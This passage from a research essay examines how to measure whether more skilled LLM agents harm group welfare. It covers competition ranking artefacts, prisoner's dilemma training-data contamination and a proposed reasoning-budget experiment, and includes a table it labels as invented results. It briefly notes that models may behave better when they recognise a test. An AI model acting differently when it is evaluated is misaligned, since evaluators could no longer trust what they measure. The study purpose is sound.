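This design tests whether agents still cooperate when their partners change, which self-play cannot do. The entrants did moderately well in negotiation, but Smith and colleagues found large gaps when agents had to persuade others or enforce norms. The contest cannot show whether skill harms welfare, because its organisers chose scenarios in which an agent can do well only by finding mutual gains, not by exploiting others.

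Rankings can also depend on other players' mistakes. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, the highest-ranked small agent in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. Games that ended early averaged fewer than 3 turns, compared with the normal 8 to 12, so an agent could rise in the ranking by following the rules while others failed to. *MINDGAMES* suggests treating a ranking as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures when errors affect more than about 30% of games and the typical failed game ends before its halfway point.

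The competition's prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". An agent that couldn't follow the format would therefore have appeared cooperative. A better model that submitted valid moves could score as less cooperative even if it was just as willing to cooperate.

### The case against relying on the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma almost certainly appears many times in language models' training data. A model may repeat what people usually say about the game, or behave better because it recognises a test. Renaming the game may not prevent this if the model can still identify it from the payoffs. In the collective-risk study, neutral wording left most models' contributions unchanged. This suggests that the game's name and moral language were not the main cause of those contributions, but a familiar structure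 could still have been.

Results from such games may also transfer poorly. An agent negotiating a delivery contract has no option labeled "cooperate", and it may lack information about what the other side wants or whether they will meet again. Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. If a model cooperates only because it is bad at strategy, it may stop cooperating as it improves.

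Even in a more realistic simulation, it is hard to tell whether a complicated negotiation failed because the agents were unwilling to cooperate or because they were confused. Researchers can instead study one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps a promise when it would gain by breaking it, can judge whom to trust, or would give up money to finish ahead of a rival. They can test each property with many different tasks, separately predict how it affects groups, and then check those predictions in full simulations.

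This approach depends on choosing the right properties and defining them well. How the properties combine also matters. An agent that always keeps its promises but cannot recognise a cheat may be easy to exploit, even though keeping promises is valuable among agents that can recognise cheats.

### A test of skill alone

Changing one thing in a fixed model gives clearer evidence than comparing models. For example, *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model was given in a social dilemma. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history and 25% with 80 rounds. The longer history probably caused the drop, since the model stayed the same. But Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost 100% of the time at every length, so even a clear effect may hold for only one model.

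Researchers could isolate skill by running one model at several reasoning budgets, which limit how much it can think before acting, while keeping its prompt, tools and memory fixed. Liang and Xu did part of this with GPT-5.2 in their supply chain, but a full test would need several more controls.

The experiment depends on a larger budget making the agent more skilled, so researchers need to measure skill separately. They could have the agent play scripted partners for whom the best reply is known, and score it with the 0-to-1 measure of individual capability from delegation games. If the agent scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at three budgets, each budget increase raises its measured skill by 0.1. If the score does not rise with the budget, the experiment can't show how skill affects welfare, even if welfare changes.

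The prompt should also state the agent's objective, which would be to maximise its own payoff in one set of runs and the total payoff for everyone affected in another. If welfare falls with skill under the selfish objective and rises under the shared one, the loss probably comes from the agent's objective. If welfare falls under both, longer reasoning may be changing how the model interprets its task, as o3's talk of bargaining suggests can happen. Another check would be to let the agent give help that nobody can return and that doesn't affect its own payoff. A change in how often it helps would then point to a change in disposition.

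The agents should play against copies of themselves, versions of themselves with different budgets, and different models. The games should include coordination, bargaining, one-shot and repeated dilemmas, a crowded resource, and a market with customers. Each game should be described in several ways so that agents are less likely to recognize it. Researchers would record the payoffs of everyone affected, including those who make no decisions, and count invalid moves separately.

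For each game, they would then report how much each step of skill changes the agent's own payoff and how much it changes total welfare. The first change minus the second is the loss to everyone else, as when an owner replaces an agent. These invented results show possible outcomes when one agent gains a step of skill and its partner stays the same.

| Invented result | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Outsiders' payoff | Welfare |
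|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | +6 | −8 | −2 | −4 |
| Transfer only | +6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| No trade-off | +6 | +2 | 0 | +8 |
| Trade-off hidden outside the pair | +6 | +5 | −15 | −4 |

In the last row, a study that recorded only the two players would report a gain of 11, although welfare falls by 4.

Researchers also need to report results for upgrades to both agents, because a loss from upgrading only one can disappear when its partner catches up, as in the stag hunt. They should avoid averaging across games, because a gain of 8 in bargaining would cancel a loss of 8 to customers in a market, and the average could hide that trade-off.

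If welfare varies between games with a standard deviation of 20, such a test would need about 390 games at each budget for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4. The collective-risk study ran ten games per condition, enough to show that contributions hardly changed with risk but too few to detect an effect of this size.

Varying the reasoning budget also tests only the skill that a model gains by thinking longer. An agent could become a better negotiator by training on thousands of negotiations, which might teach it habits as well as skill. To study that, researchers would have to save versions of one model during training, run the same games with each, and use the free-help test to check whether its willingness to cooperate had changed.
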